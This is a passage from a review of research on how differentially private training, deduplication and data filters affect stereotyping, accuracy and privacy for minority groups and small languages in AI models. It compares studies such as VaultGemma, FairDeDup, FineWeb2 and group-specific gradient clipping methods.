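Tenorio and colleagues found an apparent benefit of private pretraining. One of their tests, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,508 pairs of almost identical sentences. In each pair, one sentence expresses a stereotype about a disadvantaged group. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, and 50 is neutral. The table gives this score for CrowS-Pairs and four similar tests.

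| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| StereoSet, words within a sentence | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| StereoSet, choice of next sentence | 52.0 | 54.1 | 57.6 |
| WinoBias, where grammar does not settle the pronoun | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| WinoBias, where grammar settles the pronoun | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |

VaultGemma showed less stereotyping in the first four tests, but the results were mixed when the models generated text. Tenorio and colleagues compared how favourably the models wrote about men and women, and about Black and white people. VaultGemma had the smallest gap between groups in three of four comparisons of regard, which measures how respectfully a text portrays someone, but in none of the four comparisons of sentiment, which measures how positive the text is overall.

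The remaining tests revealed little because the models could barely do the tasks. When Tenorio and colleagues asked models to predict re-arrest or credit risk from descriptions of people's records, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. On BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups, VaultGemma answered between 31% and 36% correctly, and guessing among the three options would get about 33%. Because it was guessing, its stereotype scores on BBQ, which were close to the neutral score of 50, are not evidence that it was unbiased.

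The sentence tests have the same ambiguity. A score near 50 can mean that a model has learned to treat a stereotype as unreliable, or that it has not learned the stereotype. A model trained on no text about an ethnic group would score about 50 on sentences about that group, because nothing in its training would favor the stereotyped ones. It would also have learned nothing about the group's history, language or beliefs.

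On StereoSet, VaultGemma chose a meaningful sentence over an unrelated one 97.0% of the time in the within-sentence test and 86.9% of the time in the next-sentence test, compared with 97.2% and 88.5% for Gemma 3. VaultGemma was not just choosing at random, so its lower stereotype scores might reflect a real change in what it associates with different groups.

Tenorio and colleagues suggest that DP weakened the model's memory of frequent links between groups and stereotypes. This is difficult to reconcile with the evidence on repetition, because DP should preserve frequent patterns best. A model trained with DP should retain a widely repeated stereotype more easily than an accurate fact that appears on a few pages. Another possible explanation is that VaultGemma is a weaker model overall. Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three, was best at recognising meaningful sentences on StereoSet and had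 the highest stereotype score on all five tests. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare VaultGemma with a model of similar ability trained without DP, such as a Gemma model whose training stopped early.

### When private fine-tuning increases bias

In *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, ordinary fine-tuning reduced a model's preference for stereotypes, but private fine-tuning left it almost unchanged. The researchers fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a model with 82 million parameters, on Wikipedia text and tested it on StereoSet sentences about race and religion. The model preferred the stereotype 60.2% of the time before fine-tuning, 57.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 60.1% after private fine-tuning at ε = 3.

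The private model was no more biased than the original, although the researchers describe their result as DP amplifying bias. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the preference for stereotypes, while private fine-tuning mostly did not. This is compatible with the results from VaultGemma. If DP limits what a model learns, it could weaken stereotypes if used from the start of pretraining, but preserve them if used only in later training that would have reduced them.

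Gender bias in generated text increased with private fine-tuning. The researchers had the model complete sentences about men and women and rated the toxicity of the completions on a scale from 0 to 1. Completions about women scored 0.018 higher than those about men before fine-tuning and 0.016 higher after ordinary fine-tuning. With private fine-tuning, the difference was 0.052 at ε = 3 and 0.087 at ε = 20. A failure to learn cannot fully explain this, since the gap became much larger than in the original model.

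The researchers attribute the increase to clipping, which also limited learning from the rare 8s in the MNIST experiment. Text with many female words produced longer gradients than text with many male words, and private training widened the difference. But clipping does not explain why the toxicity gap grew as the privacy budget became looser. The researchers used the same learning rate and a batch size of only 16 for both private and ordinary training, so unsuitable settings may have contributed to the result.

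## Does deduplication remove rare voices?

DP limits how much a model learns from each piece of data, whereas deduplication changes how often each text appears. This can raise or lower a small group's share of the data, depending on whose texts have more copies. Deduplication clearly reduces memorisation, but few researchers have measured its effect on particular groups. The most direct evidence comes from image models, where deduplication slightly widened the average gaps in accuracy by gender and skin tone.

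### Two small corpora

Suppose two corpora (collections of text) each contain 900 documents from a majority and 100 from a minority. In the copied-majority corpus, the majority's documents are three copies each of 300 texts, and the minority's are all different. In the copied-minority corpus, the majority's documents are all different, and the minority's are four copies each of 25 texts. The table shows what happens when a developer keeps one copy of each text.

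| Corpus | Majority documents | Minority documents | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either corpus, before | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Copied majority, after | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| Copied minority, after | 900 | 25 | 2.7% |

The general rule is

r_after = r_before × (c_majority / c_minority)

where r is the number of minority documents per majority document, and c is the average number of copies of each text in a group. Deduplication raises r from 1/9 to 1/3 in the copied-majority corpus and lowers it from 1/9 to 1/36 in the copied-minority corpus. The minority's share grows whenever its texts have fewer copies on average than the majority's.

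Exact deduplication always leaves one copy of a text, so it only changes how often the model trains on each one. Suppose the developer trains the model on 1,000 documents in total, repeating the corpus if it runs out. Deduplication then raises the number of times the model trains on each minority text from 1 to 2.5 in the copied-majority corpus, and lowers it from 4 to about 1.1 in the copied-minority corpus. Near and semantic deduplication can also delete a text that has no exact copy.

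### What deduplication removes from web text

Lee and colleagues found near-duplicates among 3.0% of the documents in C4 and 13.6% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. Many were computer-generated pages that differed only in names, dates or places, and one group in C4 contained 250,933 documents. Others were news stories that several sites had republished. Removing advertisements and syndicated news should usually raise the share of text written by everyone else.

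The rise may be small, however. Removing 3% of a corpus can raise a group's share by at most about 3% of its former value, for example from 10% to 10.3%. A group whose own texts have many copies could lose a much larger fraction of its share. The effect would be larger on raw web pages than on C4, whose makers had already removed some repeats.

To test the effect on models, Lee and colleagues trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Copied passages made up 1.9% of the unprompted output from the version trained on the original C4. Near deduplication reduced this to 0.19%, and removing repeated 50-token passages reduced it to 0.14%. On average, the models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text about as well as the model trained on the original C4, or better, despite having less training data.

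Models trained on deduplicated data did worse than the original model on test passages that had near-copies in the original training data. Some of the original model's advantage came from having trained on nearly the same text. But the result also suggests that deduplication would reduce performance most on writing that exists online mainly as copies, such as a community's hymns or folk tales.

Lee and colleagues did not test for this kind of harm, and they say their work does not address the under-representation of some groups. They do mention two possible drawbacks of deduplication. It could make models worse at answering factual questions, which requires some memorisation. It could also remove a text's attribution but leave its content, because the name of a source often recurs across documents. A model might then learn a community's story without learning that it came from that community.

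Deduplication mostly protects the privacy of people whose text appears several times in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues generated text from a model and tried to identify which passages came from its training data. All three of their tests did little better than guessing on passages that appeared only once. For passages with many copies, the best score was 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing. Deduplication weakened two of the tests, but the third worked almost as well as before.

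In the corpus where the minority's texts are copied, deduplication would give the minority more privacy, but the model would train on those texts less often. Extra training can undo some of the protection. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes through the data roughly tripled how often a model reproduced training passages.

### Do exact copies help a model learn?

Losing copies matters only if a model learns something useful from them. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* that models answer a factual question better when more training documents are relevant to it. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. For the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM, accuracy on trivia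 questions rose from 25% with about 10 relevant documents to above 55% with about 10,000.

People who could read the background text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder. The researchers also trained a model twice, once on all of C4 and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many relevant documents, but changed it little on questions that had few, because the original model already did badly on them.

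These counts do not distinguish four independent articles about a village from four copies of one article. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, compared the two cases more directly. They wrote 120 passages of invented facts, such as the history of a government on Mars, and added them to the training of OLMo, an open model with seven billion parameters. Each passage appeared ten times, either as exact copies or as ten paraphrases, and then ordinary training continued.

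Exact copies at first raised the probability of the right answers more than paraphrases did, even when the test question used different words. The model then forgot what it had learned from copies faster, and by the end of the experiment the two methods had produced similar gains. But at the latest stage of pretraining that the researchers tested, the model forgot reworded facts equally fast with either method, and it forgot conclusions that combined several sentences slightly faster after paraphrases.

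Copies seem less useful when a model has to apply a fact. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that models recall a fact reliably only if it appears in varied forms. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained repeatedly on one sentence did much worse than models trained on varied examples on questions that required applying the fact or combining it with another.

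Repeating a text also stops helping after a point. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that performance improved up to about 20 exposures to the same text and then fell sharply, while with paraphrases it kept improving up to about 40. Paraphrasing helped only models with at least seven billion parameters, and very large batches removed most of its advantage.

The first few copies of a rare text therefore probably help a model learn from it. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model never learns a fact if it forgets each appearance before the next. In the copied-minority corpus, deduplication would lengthen the average gap between appearances of a text from 250 documents to 925, which could make some facts unlearnable. The loss could be greater in private training, which needs more repetitions. However, none of these experiments removed duplicates from a real corpus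 and then tested what the model knew about a minority.

### Semantic deduplication and images of people

Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, tested how deduplication affects demographic groups, using models that match images with captions. They started with the roughly 375 million image-caption pairs still available from LAION-400M, a dataset collected from the web. They halved it with SemDeDup, a semantic deduplication method from Abbas and colleagues. The method sorted the images into 50,000 clusters and, from each set of duplicates within a cluster, kept the image farthest from the cluster's centre.

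FairDeDup changes only the choice of which image to keep. The researchers wrote captions for 110 descriptions of people, combining age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. As the program works through a cluster, it tracks how closely the images it has kept match each description. From the next set of duplicates, it keeps the image that best matches the description with the weakest match so far. If a cluster of doctors contains few images that resemble the captions for older women, the program favours one that does.

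Pruning hardly changed general accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, the right answer was among the model's top five guesses 89.9% of the time with all the data and 89.7% with either pruned version. The researchers then tested how well the models recognised 52 categories of people, many of them occupations. The table shows how much the percentage of people classified correctly differed between groups.

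| Gap between groups, in points | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Gender, worst category | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Skin tone, average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Skin tone, worst category | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger, average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and older, average | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |

SemDeDup widened the average gender gap by 9% and the average skin-tone gap by 12%, or about one percentage point each. The age gaps narrowed slightly. FairDeDup had smaller gaps than SemDeDup in every comparison except the one between middle-aged and younger people, where its gap was 19% larger than without deduplication. Its average gender and skin-tone gaps were also wider than without deduplication.

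In a separate test, the researchers measured how much image searches for phrases such as "a photo of a smart person" over-represented some groups. SemDeDup made the results less balanced by gender, but its effects on race and age were mixed.

The cause of these changes is less clear. Each model made 16 passes through its data, so halving the data also halved the training, which could explain some of the wider gaps. Slyman and colleagues therefore deduplicated a labelled set of images ten times to check which images were removed. SemDeDup lowered the share of people whom annotators had not labelled as masculine from 32.9% to 31.9%, and FairDeDup lowered it to 32.3%. Both methods also reduced the share of people outside the largest skin tone and age categories, though FairDeDup did so less. Semantic deduplication removed images of minorities disproportionately, but the effect was small.

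Slyman and colleagues also warn that the selection inherits the biases of the model that makes the embeddings. This problem could be worse for text. If an embedding model represents a minority language poorly, it may place unrelated texts in that language close together, and the program would then delete texts that a speaker of the language would not consider duplicates. Their experiment is weak evidence about how often this happens, because it used images and an embedding model that was good at its task.

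### Small languages

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, provide the best evidence on text in different languages. They built a dataset covering more than 1,000 languages and tested each step of the process on nine: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. For each of the nine, they trained two otherwise identical models, one on the data before near deduplication and one on the data after it. Deduplication generally improved scores on reading, knowledge and reasoning tests. The improvement varied a lot between languages, with no visible link to how much text a language had.

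So deduplication does not necessarily hurt a language with little text. But each of these models learned only one language, so the comparison does not test what happens when deduplication changes a language's share of a mixed corpus. The tests also gave one score per language, which could hide losses for dialects or local knowledge. All nine languages had enough text to train a model, while many languages in the full dataset had fewer than 20 documents.

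Text in small languages may often resemble the copied-minority corpus. In 70% of the 1,868 language-script combinations in FineWeb2, more than half of the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. If several sites host the same Bible translation, deduplication would reduce that language's share of a mixed corpus. It would also raise the share of the language's other text, so a model might train on less of the language overall but more text that reflects how people use it today.

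After deduplicating, Penedo and colleagues put some repetition back, a step they call rehydration. They had recorded how many near-copies each document originally had, and they used their quality filters to estimate how text quality varied with that number. In most languages, the filters rejected a larger share of documents that had never been repeated, or had been repeated very often, than of those in between. Documents with the best number of copies therefore appeared ten times in the final data, while never-repeated documents appeared once. Rehydration improved the models' average scores.

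For a minority within a language, rehydration could be worse than deduplication. If three copies turned out to be the best number, the copied-majority corpus would contain each of the 300 majority texts ten times and each of the 100 minority texts once. The minority's share would then be 3.2%, compared with 10% at the start and 25% after deduplication. If four copies were best, the minority's share of the copied-minority corpus would be 22%. The number of copies is a reasonable sign of quality on average, but it also reflects how many sites choose to republish a group's writing.

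In *Corpora Deduplication or Duplication in Natural Language Processing of Few Resourced Languages?*, Guzmán-Landa, Torres-Moreno and colleagues (2026) took a small corpus of Nahuatl, an Indigenous language with about 1.65 million speakers in Mexico, and copied its 6.6 million words up to 30 times. They used the enlarged corpus to train simple word embeddings, which give each word or piece of a word one fixed list of numbers. They then scored how closely the embeddings' rankings of similar sentences matched those of native speakers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

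The best method scored 0.459 with the original corpus and 0.495 with ten copies. Another rose from 0.357 to 0.483 with 22 copies, and a third hardly improved. The test had only 30 reference sentences, and the researchers also used it to choose the best number of copies, which probably exaggerates the gains.

Copying a whole corpus ten times is also much the same as training on it for ten times as long, so the original embeddings may have had too little training. Embedding programs usually ignore words that appear only a few times, so copying could also have helped by lifting rare words over that limit. The study supports training longer on a small corpus, but it does not show that anyone should keep accidental duplicates.

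*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) supports this reading. A small language model trained on 100 million tokens of English web text did best after 59 passes, whether or not the text had gone through extra deduplication. A developer can therefore remove copies from a small corpus and still repeat what remains many times. This keeps each text's share equal instead of favouring texts that other sites copied.

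### How much repetition is harmful?

Repetition also harms the model as a whole. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, trained small language models on text that always included 10% repeated documents, and varied how many times each of those documents appeared. Moderate repetition did the most damage. Their largest model, with 344 million parameters, did worst when each repeated document appeared roughly 100 to 150 times. It then predicted new text only as well as a model trained without repeats using two thirds of the computation. Repeating many documents a few times, or a few documents thousands of times, usually did less harm.

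The copied-minority corpus also takes 10% of its documents from repeated texts, but with only four copies of each. For models of the size that Chudnovsky and colleagues tested, this is far below the most harmful range, so keeping the copies would probably do little harm to performance. Larger models may be more sensitive, because the most harmful number of appearances fell from about 1,400 for a model with 34 million parameters to about 155 for the largest one. If the trend continued, it would be about 50 at one billion parameters and 6 at ten billion, although the researchers warn against using the trend for exact predictions about very large models. They also measured performance only on general web text, so a minority could still benefit from repetition that made the model slightly worse on average.

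Some developers now remove duplicates less strictly. At Tencent, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, examined repeated lines and sentences in web data. Those with very many copies were mostly menus, licences and advertisements, while those with few copies included ordinary paragraphs and quotations. Their method therefore deletes a larger share of text that has more copies. For a passage with C copies, it starts from

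share of copies kept = (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1)

and then removes more copies of long passages. N is a setting that the developer chooses. With N = 50, the formula keeps 94% of the copies of a passage that appears four times and 14% of the copies of one that appears 100 times.

Applying this formula to whole documents would leave the minority's share almost unchanged in both example corpora, at 10.4% when the majority's documents are copied and 9.5% when the minority's are. Wang and colleagues report that the formula had the best overall results of the methods they compared, but they did not test how well it worked for each group separately.

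Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce warn in *xGen-small Technical Report* that too much deduplication can remove useful information about how often documents occur. For their xGen-small models, they recorded this frequency separately and kept several versions from each group of near-duplicates to include more varied wording in the training data. This could preserve two versions of a story in different dialects.

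### Blocklists and quality filters

Developers usually combine deduplication with other filters. A blocklist removes documents that contain certain words, and a quality filter scores each document and removes those that score poorly. Exact deduplication does not remove a text that appears only once, but a filter can still delete it because of its language or subject. If minority text is missing from a finished corpus, the filters may be the cause.

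In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to find documents in African-American English in 12 large training corpora. C4 exists with and without its blocklist, which allows a fairly clean comparison. The blocklist reduced the number of documents in the dialect from 447,032 to 280,604, removing 37% of them, compared with about 8% of all documents. Deas and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Dodge and colleagues that had already found this kind of disproportionate removal.

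The blocklist also changed which features of the dialect remained. Omitting a form of "to be", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering but much less prominent afterwards. Deas and colleagues suggest this could affect some speakers more than others, such as those from the South or the working class.

Of 16 automatic filters tested for language, toxicity and quality, 13 were more likely to remove web documents in African-American English than those in mainstream English. Strict filtering may also explain much of the difference in the dialect's share between corpora. It made up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which has little filtering, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages.

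These counts overstate how much genuine dialect the data contained. Native speakers checked a sample of the documents and found no recognisable features of the dialect in more than half of them. Many were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Of the texts in the filtered C4 that did have such features, the speakers judged 51% unlikely to be written by a native speaker, and most of those did not seem to be written by a human. The blocklist also removed many texts that the speakers considered offensive or stereotyped.

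Some filtering helps small languages. Programs that identify languages often confuse a small language with a larger relative, and Penedo and colleagues report that the wrong language sometimes makes up more than 90% of a small language's corpus. They removed documents that lacked words typical of the small language. In checks by speakers of three languages, this raised the share of correctly identified documents by almost 30% in some cases. A smaller corpus can therefore represent a group better than a larger one. Researchers need to compare the data before and after each step to find out which step removes real minority text. The FineWeb2 team has published its data from before and after quality filtering.

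## Can small groups have both protection and accuracy?

Several changes to private training make models more accurate for small groups without raising the overall ε. However, the groups that lose the most accuracy to DP often also have the weakest protection, and some of these changes let the model depend more on their data than on anyone else's. Many of the changes also require developers to know which group each person belongs to.

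### Unequal protection under one guarantee

The simplest way to recover lost accuracy is to accept a larger ε, but this may weaken privacy more for some groups than for others. The stated ε is calculated as if every example's gradient always had the maximum length, C. Many are shorter, and the same noise hides a short gradient better than a long one. Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, therefore tracked the length of each example's gradient during training and calculated an individual ε for each example.

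One model, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, had an overall ε of 7.8. The ε for individual images ranged from 1.0 to 7.8, and about 35% of the images reached the maximum. Images with a higher loss at the end of training generally had a higher individual ε. The average was 44.2% higher for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, than for cars, the class with the highest. For a second model, which classified faces by gender, the average ε was 35.1% higher for Asian people, for whom the model was least accurate, than for Indian people, for whom it was most accurate.

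CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so rarity can't explain the result for cats. Cats are harder to classify, so their gradients stay large. In the face data, Asian people were also the smallest of the four groups, with about 2,000 of the 15,000 images.

All of these people still have the protection that the overall ε guarantees. But if a developer raises ε by adding less noise, privacy loss will probably increase most for the groups closest to the limit. Yu and colleagues warn that giving more weight to examples from badly served groups, a common remedy in ordinary training, would also widen the gap in privacy.

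A similar conflict exists without DP. Chang and Shokri (2021, cited in Yang, Huang and colleagues, *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, 2025) found that training methods designed to make models fairer can widen the differences between groups in how much the model leaks about their training data. A likely reason is that a model can become equally accurate for a small group only by fitting that group's few examples more closely.

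Yang and colleagues measured these differences with membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a record was in the training data. They trained each model 400 times, leaving out a random set of records each time, and checked how often an attacker could tell from the model's loss whether a record had been included. They scored the risk from 0 (random guessing) to 100 (always right). On MNIST, the most exposed digit scored 4.9 points higher than the least exposed one after ordinary training, and 3.5 points higher after private training at ε = 10.

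Yang and colleagues found that DP narrowed this gap on all four datasets they tested, so weakening DP would take some protection away from the most exposed groups. Two earlier auditing methods had suggested that DP slightly widened the gap, but they used a single cut-off for the whole dataset or for each group. Yang and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each record, which revealed larger risks.

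### More data, larger batches and public pretraining

Larger batches help small groups, but they weaken privacy unless the developer enlarges the dataset in the same proportion. If the MNIST experiment had twice as many images of every digit and batches of 512 instead of 256, each image would have the same chance of being selected. The average batch would contain 4.7 eights instead of 2.3, and their best-case signal would rise from 2.9 to 5.9 times the noise.

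Having both mainly requires more computation and more data. For a model that predicts the length of hospital stays from clinical notes, Soleymani and colleagues used a batch size of 500 and made 200 passes through the data in private training, compared with a batch size of 40 and 20 passes in ordinary training. A small language may have no more text to collect, or only more pages by the same few writers, which would help little if the privacy guarantee applies to each person rather than each page.

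Yu and colleagues suggest that a trusted organisation could use individual privacy values to decide which groups to collect more data from. This could make a group easier for the model to learn and so reduce each member's exposure, but it would also put more of its members' data into the training set.

Pretraining on public data without DP reduces how much a model has to learn from sensitive data in private fine-tuning. Soleymani and colleagues cite 2021 research in which large pretrained language models, with settings and training objectives suited to the task, recovered much of the performance that is usually lost with DP.

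The benefit of pretraining depends on what the public data contains. A model pretrained mostly on standard English starts private training with small gradients for standard English and large ones for a dialect that was rare in the public data. It must then learn the dialect during private training, when learning from a small group is hardest. Pretraining could therefore raise accuracy for everyone and still widen the gap between groups.

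Existing results show that public pretraining does not reliably remove the disparities. Hansen and colleagues' hair colour model was pretrained on public data, but private fine-tuning still widened its gap between groups. The face model that Yu and colleagues tested also started from a network pretrained on a large public image collection. Private fine-tuning also does not protect any personal details in the public text used for pretraining.

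### One step with two groups

Other remedies change how DP-SGD clips gradients. Suppose a batch contains 90 examples from a majority and 10 from a minority. In the majority, 60 gradients have length 0.5 and 30 have length 2. All ten minority gradients have length 5, because the model has learned less about this group. For simplicity, assume that gradients within a group all point in the same direction. The clipping bound is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation equal to the bound (σ = 1).

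Before clipping, the majority's gradients add up to 60 × 0.5 + 30 × 2 = 90, and the minority's add up to 50. Ordinary clipping shortens every gradient longer than 1 to a length of 1, which leaves totals of 60 for the majority and 10 for the minority.

Xu and colleagues designed DPSGD-F to give each group its own clipping bound. For a group g and a base bound C₀, it is

C_g = C₀ × (1 + share of g's gradients longer than C₀ / share of the batch's gradients longer than C₀)

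In the example, 30 of the 90 majority gradients and all ten minority gradients are longer than 1, or 40 of the 100 overall. The majority's bound is therefore 1 + 0.333/0.4 = 1.83, and the minority's is 1 + 1/0.4 = 3.5. One minority example can now change the total by up to 3.5, so the noise has to grow to match, and it affects both groups.

The DPSGD-Global-Adapt method of Esipova and colleagues is based on uniform scaling, which multiplies every gradient by the same number. In the example, dividing them all by 5 shortens the longest one to 1, so the noise can stay at 1.

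| | No clipping or noise | Ordinary clipping | Group-specific clipping | Uniform scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority total | 90 | 60 | 85 | 18 |
| Minority total | 50 | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| Noise in any one direction | 0 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Majority total ÷ noise | – | 60 | 24 | 18 |
| Minority total ÷ noise | – | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Minority total ÷ majority total | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

Both remedies improve the balance between the groups, but neither raises the minority's signal-to-noise ratio, which stays at 10 in every private version. Ordinary clipping cuts the minority's influence from 0.56 of the majority's to 0.17. Group-specific clipping restores much of that influence, and uniform scaling restores all of it. Both weaken the majority's signal, though it remains strong enough here. If the batch contained only one minority example, that group's signal would be no larger than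 the noise under any of the three methods, so better clipping can't make up for having too little data.

Group-specific clipping also gives the majority more protection than the minority. A majority example can change the total by at most 1.83, about half the limit for a minority example. The noise is the same for both, so the majority gets roughly twice as much protection in each step. The minority still has the guarantee set by the overall ε, but the majority has a stronger one. Xu and colleagues intend this, since they aim to make groups lose equal accuracy.

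### Results with group-specific clipping

Xu and colleagues compared DPSGD-F with ordinary DP-SGD and with a simpler method that reweights examples so that every group counts equally. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method lost compared with a model trained without DP. The last two rows use a version of the Dutch census data with 30,000 men and 10,000 women.

| Group | DP-SGD | Reweighting | DPSGD-F |
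|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2s | 7.1 | 15.1 | 2.8 |
| MNIST, rare 8s | 68.1 | 15.1 | 4.3 |
| Adult, men | 7.4 | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| Adult, women | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Dutch, men | 8.6 | 14.2 | 2.8 |
| Dutch, women | 24.0 | 2.5 gained | 4.4 |

Reweighting equalised the losses on MNIST, but it doubled the loss for the 2s. It changed nothing on Adult, where men lost more accuracy despite being the larger group. It overcorrected on the Dutch data. DPSGD-F worked better because it responds to gradient lengths instead of group size.

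Some of the improvement probably came from longer training steps, because Xu and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed and a larger clipping bound therefore lengthened each step. When they raised the bound from 1 to 5 in ordinary DP-SGD, the accuracy loss for the 8s fell from 68.1 points to 11.0, and overall accuracy was slightly higher than with DPSGD-F. But the 2s lost only 1.5 points, so a gap of 9.5 points remained between the two digits, compared with 1.5 points under DPSGD-F.

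DPSGD-F may work less well for very rare groups. To set the bounds privately, it counts the long and short gradients in each group and adds noise to the counts. On MNIST, the noise had a standard deviation of 8, which was large enough that the counts used only about 0.01 of the privacy budget. The average batch contained only 2.3 images of the digit 8, so the estimate for that digit must have been very unreliable in any one batch. For a dialect with one example in every hundred batches, the counts would be almost entirely noise.

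### Clipping without group labels

DPSGD-Global-Adapt does not require group labels. It adjusts its scaling threshold during training because a single extreme gradient could otherwise force it to shrink all the others. Esipova and colleagues reported better accuracy and smaller gaps between groups than with DP-SGD on four datasets, but they used only one fixed set of settings.

Demelius and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with many settings. It did better than DP-SGD in most cases on three of them. On COMPAS, the re-arrest dataset, it made little difference and sometimes lowered performance, and on MNIST it occasionally widened the gap between the 2s and the 8s. It significantly narrowed the accuracy gap on Adult and the photographs of faces with settings reused from ordinary training, and on the faces and MNIST with settings tuned for private training.

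Demelius and colleagues conclude that the method is not a robust solution, though it rarely does harm. With tuned models, it helped only on the two image datasets, where tuning alone had not narrowed the accuracy gap. It may therefore be most useful where tuning is not enough.

Soleymani and colleagues proposed another method without group labels, SoftAdaClip, which replaces the sharp cut-off in clipping with a smooth curve. A gradient of length ‖g‖ gets the new length

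‖g‖ × tanh(C/‖g‖)

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from 0 and levels off at 1. With C = 1, gradients of length 1.1 and 1.2 shrink to about 0.79 and 0.82, whereas ordinary clipping would give both a length of 1. The method also adjusts C during training so that a chosen share of gradients stays below it.

The smooth curve preserves very little of the difference between long gradients. With C = 1, the gradient lengths of 11 and 110 from the end of the original MNIST experiment would become 0.997 and 1.000. In the two-group example, the curve would raise the minority's influence only from 16.7% to 17.4% of the majority's.

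Even so, SoftAdaClip had the smallest difference in loss between groups in seven of nine comparisons with DP-SGD and with a method that adjusts C but clips sharply. The experiments used clinical notes, intensive-care records and the Adult dataset, all at ε = 8. SoftAdaClip's differences were up to 87% smaller than DP-SGD's, and its accuracy was never more than 1% below that of the sharp adaptive method. Neither the smooth curve with a fixed bound nor the adaptive bound with sharp clipping consistently helped, so it is unclear why the combination worked.

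A smaller gap can also come with worse results for everyone. On the Adult dataset, Soleymani and colleagues report a gap in loss between men and women of 0.168 with SoftAdaClip, compared with 0.21 in the published results for DPSGD-Global-Adapt. But SoftAdaClip's losses were higher for both men (0.532 versus 0.39) and women (0.364 versus 0.18). The figures come from separate experiments, so they do not show which method is better.

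### Equalising privacy instead of accuracy

Yang and colleagues designed DP-SGD-S to protect groups more equally. It estimates how strongly each group's average gradient influences training, then tightens the clipping bound for groups with a large influence and loosens it for the others. The table shows its results at ε = 10. The privacy gap is the difference in attack score between the most and least exposed groups.

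| Dataset | Privacy gap, no DP | Privacy gap, DP-SGD | Privacy gap, DP-SGD-S | Accuracy, DP-SGD | Accuracy, DP-SGD-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.92 | 3.54 | 2.92 | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| Adult | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| Law students | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 89.7% | 89.6% |
| Faces | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 86.8% | 84.6% |

The method narrowed the gap everywhere, and in more than 90% of cases it did not increase the risk for groups that were already well protected. Accuracy fell by about two points on each image dataset. It barely fell on Adult and the law data, but the gaps there were already below one point with DP-SGD. Yang and colleagues also found that any existing unfairness in the models' predictions remained.

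DP-SGD-S and DPSGD-F can treat the same group in opposite ways. In the two-group example, the minority has the longer average gradient, so DPSGD-F raises the group's clipping bound to help the model learn, while DP-SGD-S would lower it to limit exposure. A developer who uses clipping to help such a group therefore has to decide whether accuracy or privacy matters more.

The conflict may ease as training continues, because gradients shrink once a model has learned a group. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the average gradient for the rare 8s at the end of training was 100 with DP-SGD and 2.5 with DPSGD-F. The DP-SGD average is far above its clipping bound, so those images used the full privacy budget at every step. The DPSGD-F average may have been below the bound for the 8s, which reached about 3. Some images of 8s could therefore have been classified more accurately while also being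 somewhat better protected than their bound implied. Xu and colleagues did not calculate privacy values for individual images, so this is an inference.

Another approach is private training with group DRO, which gives extra weight to the group with the highest loss. It clearly narrowed the gap on only one of Hansen and colleagues' datasets, with some drop in overall accuracy. Yu and colleagues expect this kind of reweighting to make privacy less equal.

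### Who counts as a member of the group?

DPSGD-F, DP-SGD-S and group DRO need a group label for every training example. SoftAdaClip and DPSGD-Global-Adapt do not, but a developer still needs labels for some test data to check whether the methods helped. These labels may record ethnicity, religion or disability, which are among the details people most want to keep private.

DP can protect the labels in the finished model. In DPSGD-F, for instance, the noise added to the group counts limits what anyone could learn about one person's group. But the developer still has to collect and store the labels, and a thief or a government could obtain them without using the model.

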